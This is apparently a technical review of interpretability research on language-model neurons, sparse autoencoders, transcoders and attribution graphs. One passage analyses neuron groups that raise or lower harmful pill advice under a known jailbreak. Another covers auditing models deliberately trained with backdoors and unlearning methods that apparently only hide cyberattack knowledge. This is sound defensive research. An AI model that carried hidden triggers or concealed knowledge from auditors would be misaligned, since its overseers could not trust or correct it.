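Researchers with a hypothesis about the intermediate steps can search for matching neurons without relying on descriptions. Arora and colleagues did this with 10,000 addition problems using the numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit of the answer, they looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated problems with that digit from the others.

They measured the separation with AUROC, the chance that a random problem with the digit gets a higher score than a random problem without it. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's score separates the two groups no better than chance, while values near 0 or 1 mean it separates them almost perfectly. Each of the ten digits had at least one neuron with a value of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The best neuron for answers ending in 1 had an AUROC of 0.999.

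A search through so many neurons could find good matches by chance, so the researchers also looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the answer by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which shouldn't matter in ordinary decimal addition, the values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the digit neurons are unlikely to be chance matches.

No one would have found most of these neurons from their automatic descriptions, many of which mention only numbers, dates or lists. The description of one neuron for answers ending in 7 hints at its role, but only through examples of years ending in 7.

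Not every step has its own neuron. In another test, the model had to give the opposite of a word in nine languages. The researchers found neurons for the language, for the word's meaning and for the relevant dimension, such as temperature. Unlike with capitals, they found no single neuron that represented "opposite" in every prompt.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

In *ADAG* (April 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues set out to automate the steps they had done by hand in the Texas case. ADAG starts with a circuit, sorts its neurons into groups and writes a description of each group.

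ADAG compares two neurons using two lists of numbers for each neuron on each prompt. The first list shows how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation. The second shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits. Two neurons belong together if they have similar values on both lists.

Descriptions of a neuron usually rely on the text near where it is active, so they can miss what caused the activation. In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens alone explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. ADAG's lists also include tokens much further back.

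ADAG sets any negative similarity to zero, then combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. If the similarity is 0.9 for the input lists and 0.1 for the output lists, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If the output similarity is negative, the result is zero. This keeps apart neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the answer in opposite directions. If they were grouped together, their effects could cancel when a researcher steers the group.

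The method then averages these values over the prompts in which both neurons appear and applies a standard clustering algorithm. On the capitals questions with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10 to 23% of pairs under three standard clustering methods. But the groups were not sharply separated. ADAG scored 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups.

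A language model then writes candidate descriptions for each group. Another model predicts the group's numbers from each description, and ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On eight groups the researchers had assembled by hand for the Texas question, the best automatic descriptions of inputs were about as good as a human expert's, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For outputs, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. The automatic method had an advantage in this comparison because it could choose the best of 20 attempts.

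ADAG also found the main steps of the Texas circuit without anyone selecting the neurons. The researchers set the activations in each group to zero and looked at the model's answer:

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" has a probability of 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
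| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

"Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighboring state. These results are more convincing than those from the earlier steering because the researchers used the same intervention for every group, without choosing a multiplier for each. Most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers when removed alone.

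### A test on harmful medical advice

The researchers also applied ADAG to a behavior whose mechanism was unknown. A known jailbreak sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct advise a user to take five leftover pills at once, and small changes to the wording make this advice far more or less likely. The researchers traced circuits for about 150 versions of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then ran the original prompt with each group's activations set to zero or doubled, and asked a language model to judge 50 responses for each intervention.

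| Group's label | Neurons | Harmful responses, set to zero | Harmful responses, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behaved as their labels suggest. One responds to the word "pills" and seems to steer the model towards a safe answer. The other responds to the word "ridiculous", which the user uses to describe the model's earlier advice, and makes a harmful answer more likely. Some of the changes also damaged the model more generally. When the researchers set the "Pills safety redirect" group to zero, 21% of responses were incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

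Removing either of the other two groups had the opposite effect from what its label suggests. Removing the group labeled as deflecting unsafe requests eliminated harmful answers, and removing "Unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful answers. ADAG bases its descriptions on attribution scores, so a label can fit those scores well and still be misleading about what happens when the group is removed.

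Researchers must also choose the number of groups by hand. Using fewer groups makes each one more likely to mix neurons with different roles, but using more makes the circuit harder to read.

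## Surveys of whole models: how many neurons matter and how many can be described

Each circuit so far covers one behavior, such as verb agreement or naming a state capital. Finding 200 readable neurons for one behavior tells us little about the other 458,000 or so in Llama 3.1 8B, which may be much harder to describe. To test whether neurons work as a general unit of explanation, researchers have surveyed whole models on ordinary text to estimate how many neurons a model needs for a typical prediction and how many of its neurons people can describe accurately.

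### Describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize the procedure, which has three steps for each neuron:

1. **Describe.** GPT-4 sees some of the texts that activate the neuron most, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description. The texts come from the top 20 in a set of 50,000.
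2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 sees only the description and a text, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the estimated and the real activations. A perfect description scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

A description can miss much of what a neuron responds to and still score fairly well. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly and equally often to recipes and to chess, but the description mentions only recipes. If both topics are rare and the simulation predicts the neuron's activation correctly on every recipe, the correlation between simulated and real activations is about 0.71.

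Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly even by this lenient standard. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a score of at least 0.8, and most of those were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, which corresponds to explaining about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply when the researchers tried the method on larger models.

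The scores also depended on the text used for scoring. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron, which gave higher scores.

They then searched for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe better. In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of single neurons. The search had adjusted each direction to raise its score, so this result shows that some directions are easy to describe, but not that the model uses them. At the time, it still looked like a good reason to give up on neurons.

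In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the descriptions more strictly. They checked whether a neuron was active on all texts that refer to the concept in its description and on no others, and whether changing its activation changed what the model did with that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates on the first test, and the second test gave little evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied.

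OpenAI had acknowledged a related weakness in the descriptions, which cover what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then does. The description "active on periods" would fit a neuron that makes the model capitalize the next word as well as one that helps count sentences.

### Better descriptions for Llama

In 2024, Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using one model built to write descriptions and another to score them. They also described a sample of neurons by hand. The automatic descriptions averaged a score of 0.61, slightly above the 0.55 for the human ones.

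This is a large improvement on 2023, but the two projects used different models, texts and scoring systems, so we can't tell how much of it comes from better descriptions. People who study a neuron carefully only reach 0.55, so better writing alone may not raise the scores much further. The neurons may be too complicated for a short description, or the scoring model may be bad at turning a good description into numbers.

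Choi and colleagues' descriptions still cover only the neurons' inputs. For example, their description of the neuron that adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel does not mention John.

### Counting neurons that are never active

Other surveys count neurons without describing them. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, 2024) recorded only whether each neuron was active, in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were "dead", meaning they were never active on a large, varied collection of text. Many of the others responded to one token or short phrase, and some responded mainly to a token's position in the text. Larger models had more dead neurons and more neurons that responded to single tokens.

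This method works for OPT because its neurons use ReLU, so an inactive neuron's activation is exactly zero. SwiGLU activations are almost never exactly zero, so researchers who study current models have to decide how weak an activation must be before they can ignore it. The most direct test is to remove the weak activations and measure how much worse the model gets.

### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

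In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the router sends a token to a few experts that together contain 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 3,776 (92.2%) to zero. They selected the 320 separately for each token, so the neurons kept could differ between tokens.

The model's loss on text rose by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

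Removing so many activations does little harm, probably in part because weak contributions mostly cancel. Suppose each of the 3,776 weak neurons has an activation of 0.05 and a write vector of length 1. Their contributions would add up to a vector of length 189 if the write vectors all pointed the same way, but only about 0.05 × √3,776, or 3.1, if they pointed in random directions. That is about what a single neuron with an activation of 3 would add.

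The average loss can also hide serious damage to a few predictions. A rise from 2.0 to 2.058 could mean that every token becomes slightly less likely, or that 99 tokens out of 100 are unaffected while the probability of the hundredth falls by a factor of about 330. If the affected tokens are the key steps in a calculation, the model may lose an important ability with little change in its loss.

The paper shows signs of this in its work on restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which occur when a neuron's gate value and up value are both negative. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so double-negative activations are usually small, and a researcher who keeps only the strongest activations will discard most of them.

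Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron has most of its influence on later computation when its activation is above its own 97th percentile or below its 3rd. That is about 6% of the time, which roughly matches the 7.8% of activations they kept.

### Sorting a neuron's activations into modes

The next step was to count the different things a neuron does when it is strongly active. Earlier surveys compared the texts that activate a neuron, while Tigges and colleagues compared the computations around it, which addresses OpenAI's example of the neuron for periods. For a given strong activation, they traced the earlier neurons that caused it and the later neurons it affected, which together they call a subcircuit. They then grouped each neuron's subcircuits into clusters, or modes.

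One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode. With invented details, three of its subcircuits might look like this:

| Text | Earlier neurons that activate it | Later neurons it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A guide to Denver | Cities, state capitals | Names of states |
| A review of ski resorts | Skiing, mountain towns | Names of states |
| A report on a storm | Wind, storm damage | Types of severe weather |

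The guide and the review have different topics, but the neuron has the same function in both, so they could belong to one mode. In the storm report, both sides of the subcircuit are different, so the report belongs to another mode.

Most neurons in Qwen had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few important modes, which the researchers could usually identify. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

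This defines a neuron's "job" better than asking whether two topics seem related, because it depends less on a person's ability to think of a connection. But the result still depends on the choice of clustering method. In the table, the guide and the review share their later neurons but not their earlier ones, so a method that gives more weight to the earlier neurons, or that requires greater similarity, would count them as two modes. The same is true of the "John" neuron, whose inputs are unrelated but whose output is always the same.

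A rare mode can also matter a great deal on the texts where it occurs. Suppose the tornado mode accounts for 2% of the neuron's total effect. The neuron then counts as having one dominant mode, but ablating it to remove information about Colorado might still damage the model's weather reports.

### Testing descriptions on Qwen's neurons

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description after looking at a fixed set of texts. Tigges and colleagues instead used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. They then gave the descriptions to other models and tested them in several ways:

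| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% accuracy when the alternative is random text |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token | Recovers 73% of the damage from ablation that could be restored |
| Write a text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Describing the Colorado neuron as "places in the western United States" would be too broad, but that description would still do well against random text. Testing it on passages about Utah would be harder.

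Strong activations are also rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the model that reads the description is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. Out of 100,000 passages, the model would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron, but it would also pick out 4,995 that do not, so only about 2% of its positive predictions would be right. Its false alarm rate may be much lower than 5%, but we can't work out that rate from an accuracy of 95% alone.

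The simulation test is more demanding, because it measures the effect on the model. Bills and colleagues had proposed a similar test, replacing a neuron's activations with simulated ones and measuring how much the model's predictions changed, but they mostly used correlation because it took less computing. In Tigges and colleagues' version, the 73% is a share of the damage that could be undone, which may be less than the total damage. For example, if ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this can be undone, a score of 73% means the simulation undoes 0.0058, or 58% of the total.

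Using a description to write a text that activates a neuron very strongly shows that the description captures at least one thing the neuron responds to, but it may miss others. For example, if a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a description that leaves out tornadoes could still lead to a text about Colorado that activates the neuron more strongly than any earlier text.

None of these tests covers weak activations, which make up most of a neuron's activity. Tigges and colleagues found that their descriptions became more precise as activations became stronger, so the descriptions probably fit weak activations badly. Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job also depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. Ignoring them is a reasonable simplification for someone who wants to know what a neuron mostly does. It is riskier for someone who wants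 to rule out a particular behavior in a model, since many weak activations could together produce an effect that no description covers.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In November 2026, inneratom-ai published measurements on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study let loss rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues, and measured how many of its strongest activations each model had to keep on each token.

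In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. But they had so many more neurons that the *number* they needed still went up. The calculation for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models is:

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | 18 × 2,048 = 36,864 | 62 × 21,504 = 1,333,248 | 36.2 |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | 0.57 |
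| Number needed per token | About 14,000 | About 286,000 | 20.5 |

Part of the increase comes from the larger model having more layers, but the number per layer also rises sixfold, from about 780 to about 4,600.

The increase was smaller in the other families:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
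| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Whether larger models are "sparser" therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons they use or the number. The share describes how selectively a model uses its neurons. The number matters more to someone who hopes to read everything behind a prediction, because 286,000 neurons per token is too many for anyone to read.

Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a stricter limit for them, which complicates both trends. If the loss is 3.0 in a small model and 2.0 in a large one, the limit allows a rise of 0.087 in the small model but only 0.058 in the large one. With the same absolute limit for both, the number of neurons needed would probably rise less steeply with model size. The study also ranks neurons by activation strength, but a strong activation does not always affect the prediction. Fewer neurons might be needed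 if they were ranked by attribution.

### The shared expert and the router

inneratom-ai also re-examined the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert for all tokens, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched when they ablated the other neurons, so the 7.8% does not include it.

The shared expert has 512 neurons. If all of them count as kept, the model uses 320 + 512 = 832 neurons out of 4,608, or 18%. But some of the shared expert's neurons are also weakly active. When inneratom-ai ranked all 4,608 together, the model stayed within the 2.9% limit with 12% of them, or about 550 per layer. The fairest figure for this model is therefore 12%, which is about 1.5 times the original 7.8% but well below the 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model.

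Mixture-of-experts models also have an advantage in such comparisons because the router excludes most of a layer's neurons before the count. Routing can also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, but inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this affects the Qwen model.

### Thousands of neurons per token, hundreds per task

An 8-billion-parameter Granite model needs about 170,000 neurons to predict a token. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size. The results are compatible because they measure different things.

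The main difference is what the neurons have to achieve. After "The secretaries near the cars", the agreement circuit only has to give "have" a higher score than "has". To keep the loss low, the model also has to give suitable probabilities to "were", "waited", "and" and every other token in its vocabulary. If this involved 500 separate distinctions, each needing 200 neurons of its own, the model would need 100,000 neurons, even though the circuit for each distinction is small.

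The kind of ablation matters too. Arora and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons outside the circuit with their averages, which kept everything the test sentences had in common, including that a verb was likely to come next. The surveys set weak activations to zero, which also removes this shared contribution.

Finally, Arora and colleagues selected neurons by how much they affected the choice of verb. A neuron that is strongly active because the text is about offices counts towards the 170,000 but would not be in the agreement circuit.

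### Small groups across ten million prompts

If each distinction has a small circuit, we should be able to find these circuits using ordinary text, without choosing tasks in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tried this in Llama-3.1-8B.

Shilov and colleagues ran the model on ten million prompts and used gradients to find the five most important neurons in each layer for the model's top prediction. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance. For example, two neurons that each appear on 1% of the prompts would appear together on about 1,000 prompts by chance. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups, which they call communities.

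The researchers tested the communities on ten million new prompts, always within a chosen set of layers. A community explains those layers' contribution to a prediction if it meets three conditions:

- Ablating the community changes the prediction substantially.
- Ablating nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it substantially.
- Ablating nearly all of them except the community changes it very little.

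("Nearly all" because the tests always keep a few neurons that are important on more than 20% of prompts.)

One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On prompts that end in "an", ablating these six neurons changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, from a starting value of 0.57. When the researchers instead kept these six and four of the neurons that the tests always keep, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the probability changed by only 0.08.

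The six neurons can also replace one another. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, even though one neuron in layer 14 could produce most of the effect alone. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron disrupted the prediction. A survey that ablated one neuron at a time would have found the copying neuron but missed all six neurons for "an".

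Communities of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained at least 12 layers on 3.3% of the prompts. Many of the communities handle common phrases, such as the "each" in "each other". The few that handle grammar apply to many prompts.

So some predictions in ordinary text depend at least partly on small, reusable groups of neurons. But the tests leave all the other layers and the attention heads running, so even on these prompts the group is only part of the explanation. On the remaining 90% of prompts, Shilov and colleagues cannot tell whether no small group exists or their method missed it. They looked only at the last token of each prompt, and each clustering assigned each neuron to only one group, so the method would miss many circuits that span several tokens or share neurons.

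### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Neurons may be useful even if nobody can explain a whole prediction with them. Shone and Dunlap compared them with the trained tools researchers normally use to detect and control what a model does. These include probes, which need labeled examples, and sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from the model's activations. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires neither labeled examples nor a learned dictionary.

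Shone and Dunlap looked for suitable neurons using the texts that activate each neuron most, automatically generated descriptions, and the tokens that the J-lens gives for each neuron's write vector. An AI agent or a simple similarity search then picked the neurons that best matched a topic.

The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This is expected, since a classifier can combine thousands of neurons and is trained to reduce its errors. Selected neurons are therefore most useful when there are no labeled examples, for instance because a type of misuse is new.

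Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. A researcher can use a neuron's write vector as the steering vector without training one.

*Neuron Persona Library* applies steering to all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B. Its creators pushed the model along each neuron's write vector, once in each direction, and asked, "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when steered with one neuron in layer 7.

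Such replies reveal little about what the neurons normally do. The push was up to 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector, which is probably far more than a single neuron ever adds. The test used only one question, and another language model sorted the replies without a human check. Reruns of 580 of the clear personas changed only how the prompts were batched, and 536 of those personas came back every time.

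### Auditing fine-tuned models

Neurons have another advantage when a developer fine-tunes a model, or trains it further. The fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the original, so a researcher can compare them one by one. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that other researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden flaws. Some had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

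Shone and Dunlap found neurons behind the trained behaviors and used them to build auditing methods that work from the weights. They report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. Fine-tuning mostly reused neurons' existing functions, so descriptions made for the original model can still be informative about the fine-tuned model. Comparing the two usually requires access to the original model, which the developer of a closed model may not provide.

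Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. These models give fewer correct answers on a test of such knowledge, but lower scores don't show whether the knowledge is gone. After comparing neurons before and after unlearning, they concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Methods whose effects carry over to new questions seem to work like a backdoor, in which certain inputs trigger the loss of accuracy while the facts may remain in the weights.

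## Units between a neuron and an MLP block

From 2023 to 2025, researchers who wanted units smaller than an MLP block usually built their own instead of using neurons, because of the evidence for superposition. Most trained a second network to extract learned features. Others used the experts in mixture-of-experts models as units, or trained the model itself differently to make its neurons easier to interpret.

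### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector x from the model, such as the residual stream at one layer, and computes

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

The encoder E and the offset b turn x into a list f with one activation per feature. This list is usually many times longer than x. The decoder D and the offset c turn the list back into an approximation of x. Each column of D is the fixed direction of one feature, so the approximation is a sum of directions scaled by activations, just as an MLP block's output is a sum of write vectors scaled by activations. Training minimizes

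‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the approximation error. The second penalizes the activations, with weight λ. The columns of D usually have a fixed length, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

The penalty matters because different sums of features can give the same vector. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the directions were 120 degrees apart. The vector (0.5, 0.87) is d₁ + d₂, but because the three directions add up to zero, it is also 2d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃. The activations add up to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty pushes training toward the first.

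The penalty also makes activations too small. If a single feature is present with strength 1, the SAE minimizes (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the activation. The best f is 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Newer designs reduce this problem. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations and needs no penalty, while the JumpReLU activation function leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

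*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that automatic descriptions fitted SAE features better than they fitted the alternatives tested. Single entries of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. Features in small dictionaries were about as interpretable as those in large ones, although small dictionaries reproduced the model's activations less accurately. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't measure how much of the model a dictionary explains.

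### Features that split or have holes

Researchers choose the number of features, and that choice affects what the features mean. In a larger dictionary, one general feature may split into several specific ones. Anthropic researchers took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that makes the model produce that word. No feature was active on all twelve, and features became less general as the dictionary grew.

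A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose texts about New York contain a "US city" direction and a perpendicular "New York" direction, each with strength 1. With one feature for each, the activations add up to 2. But the SAE can learn a single feature along the sum of the two directions, which gives an equally accurate approximation with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is lower for this solution, so the "US city" feature ends up inactive on texts about New York.

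This can mislead someone tracing a circuit, because ablating the "US city" feature would have no effect on a prompt about New York, even if the model relied on New York being a US city.

### Features of untrained models

A more basic concern is whether readable features reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input vector had entries and kept 32 of them active at a time.

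To score each feature, a language model wrote a description of it from texts that activated it. It was then given new texts with some tokens marked, and predicted from the description whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. In the larger models, features from the trained and random versions had similar scores. Scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced a token's usual vector with fresh random noise at every occurrence.

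A random network can produce readable features because its input is still ordinary text. The word "river" enters as the same vector each time, and the network's activations preserve much of that regularity, so an SAE can find a "river" feature even though the model has learned nothing about rivers.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The scores also separated trained from random versions better in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. A good description is still weak evidence that the model uses a feature, but given these differences, the result doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless.

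### Transcoders

An SAE describes a vector but not the computation that produced it, so a researcher tracing a circuit from a feature before an MLP block to a feature after it still has to go through the neurons in between. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

The transcoders used to re-examine greater-than avoid this step. A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE, but it takes an MLP block's input and learns to predict the block's output, so it can replace the block.

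The connection between two features then has a simple form. If feature i belongs to an earlier block and feature j to a later one, feature i directly adds

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of feature j, where dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. The activation fᵢ depends on the text, but the product dᵢ · eⱼ is always the same. If the product is 0.3 and the activation is 2, feature i contributes 0.6.

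Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

### Features that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature often appears many times. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven features in a row that all represented Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, merged such repetitions with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

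a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output there. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, trained CLTs on a small research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest ones had these properties:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
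| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

They then replaced all the research model's MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions. The resulting model's top token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong and those where its confidence was 80% or more, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, errors in early layers affect the inputs of later ones, so a modest error in each layer can change the final answer.

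Training a CLT is the most compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on an H100, a type of GPU, for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model. Others can reuse a trained CLT. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, a public library now supports attribution graphs for several open models.

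### Attribution graphs

A model that gives the right answer only half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version:

1. Run the original model and store its attention weights and the numbers by which it normalizes the stream.
2. Hold these values fixed.
3. Replace each MLP output with the CLT's prediction plus whatever the prediction missed. The missing part becomes an "error node".
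4. Calculate how much each active feature, prompt token and error node adds to the input of every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt only because the error nodes compensate for every difference, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The last step typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behavior by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain.

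An error node has no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. The losses compound over several steps: if 10% of the input at each step comes from errors, only 0.9³, or 73%, of the influence along a three-step path traces back to the prompt. In one example with 10 million features, the share was 61% for a CLT and 37% for separate transcoders. CLTs have an advantage because their paths are shorter.

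*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example was the question about Dallas that Arora and colleagues later traced through neurons. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features that promote "Austin". A weaker route went directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

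### How the model adds 36 and 59

Addition gives a more detailed test, because researchers can record each feature's activation on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. On the last-digit path, one group of features was active when the numbers ended in 6 and 9 and promoted answers ending in 5.

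The model needs features for specific pairs of digits for the same reason it needs neurons for combinations of first name and surname when it looks up an athlete's sport. If each number adds a fixed amount to a feature's input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active on both of the first two sums must then be active on at least one of the other two, so it can't represent "the sum is 5".

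The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activations of selected features. When they reversed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92. The paths are separate, as the graph suggests, but the graph doesn't reliably predict exact answers.

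### What the graphs leave out

Like RelP, attribution graphs hold the attention weights fixed, so they can show what information moved between tokens, but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on option B. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year, because the model did that when choosing where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues describe some graphs of this kind as essentially useless.

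Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When a user scrambled the text of a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

Features that reproduce the MLP outputs may compute them differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this.

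For example, suppose layer 1 of a model writes p when A and B are both present, and layer 2 writes q when p and C are both present. A faithful CLT has one feature for each step, and both are active when A, B and C are all present. Another CLT could use one feature that detects A, B and C together in layer 1 and writes both p and q, plus a second feature for A and B without C. At most one of these is active at a time, so the penalty is lower. The outputs are the same, but the graph now goes directly from A, B and C to q instead of passing through p.

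This bias tends to omit real steps rather than add false ones, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step. But it does make a short path unreliable evidence that the model answered in one step.

Tests on the original model gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Changing the activations in both the original and the corrected model had similar effects one layer later, but the two models diverged over further layers.

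### How neurons did as a baseline

Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs from neurons. They set every activation below a threshold to zero and used the rest as nodes. CLTs did better than separate transcoders on most measures, and both did much better than the neurons.

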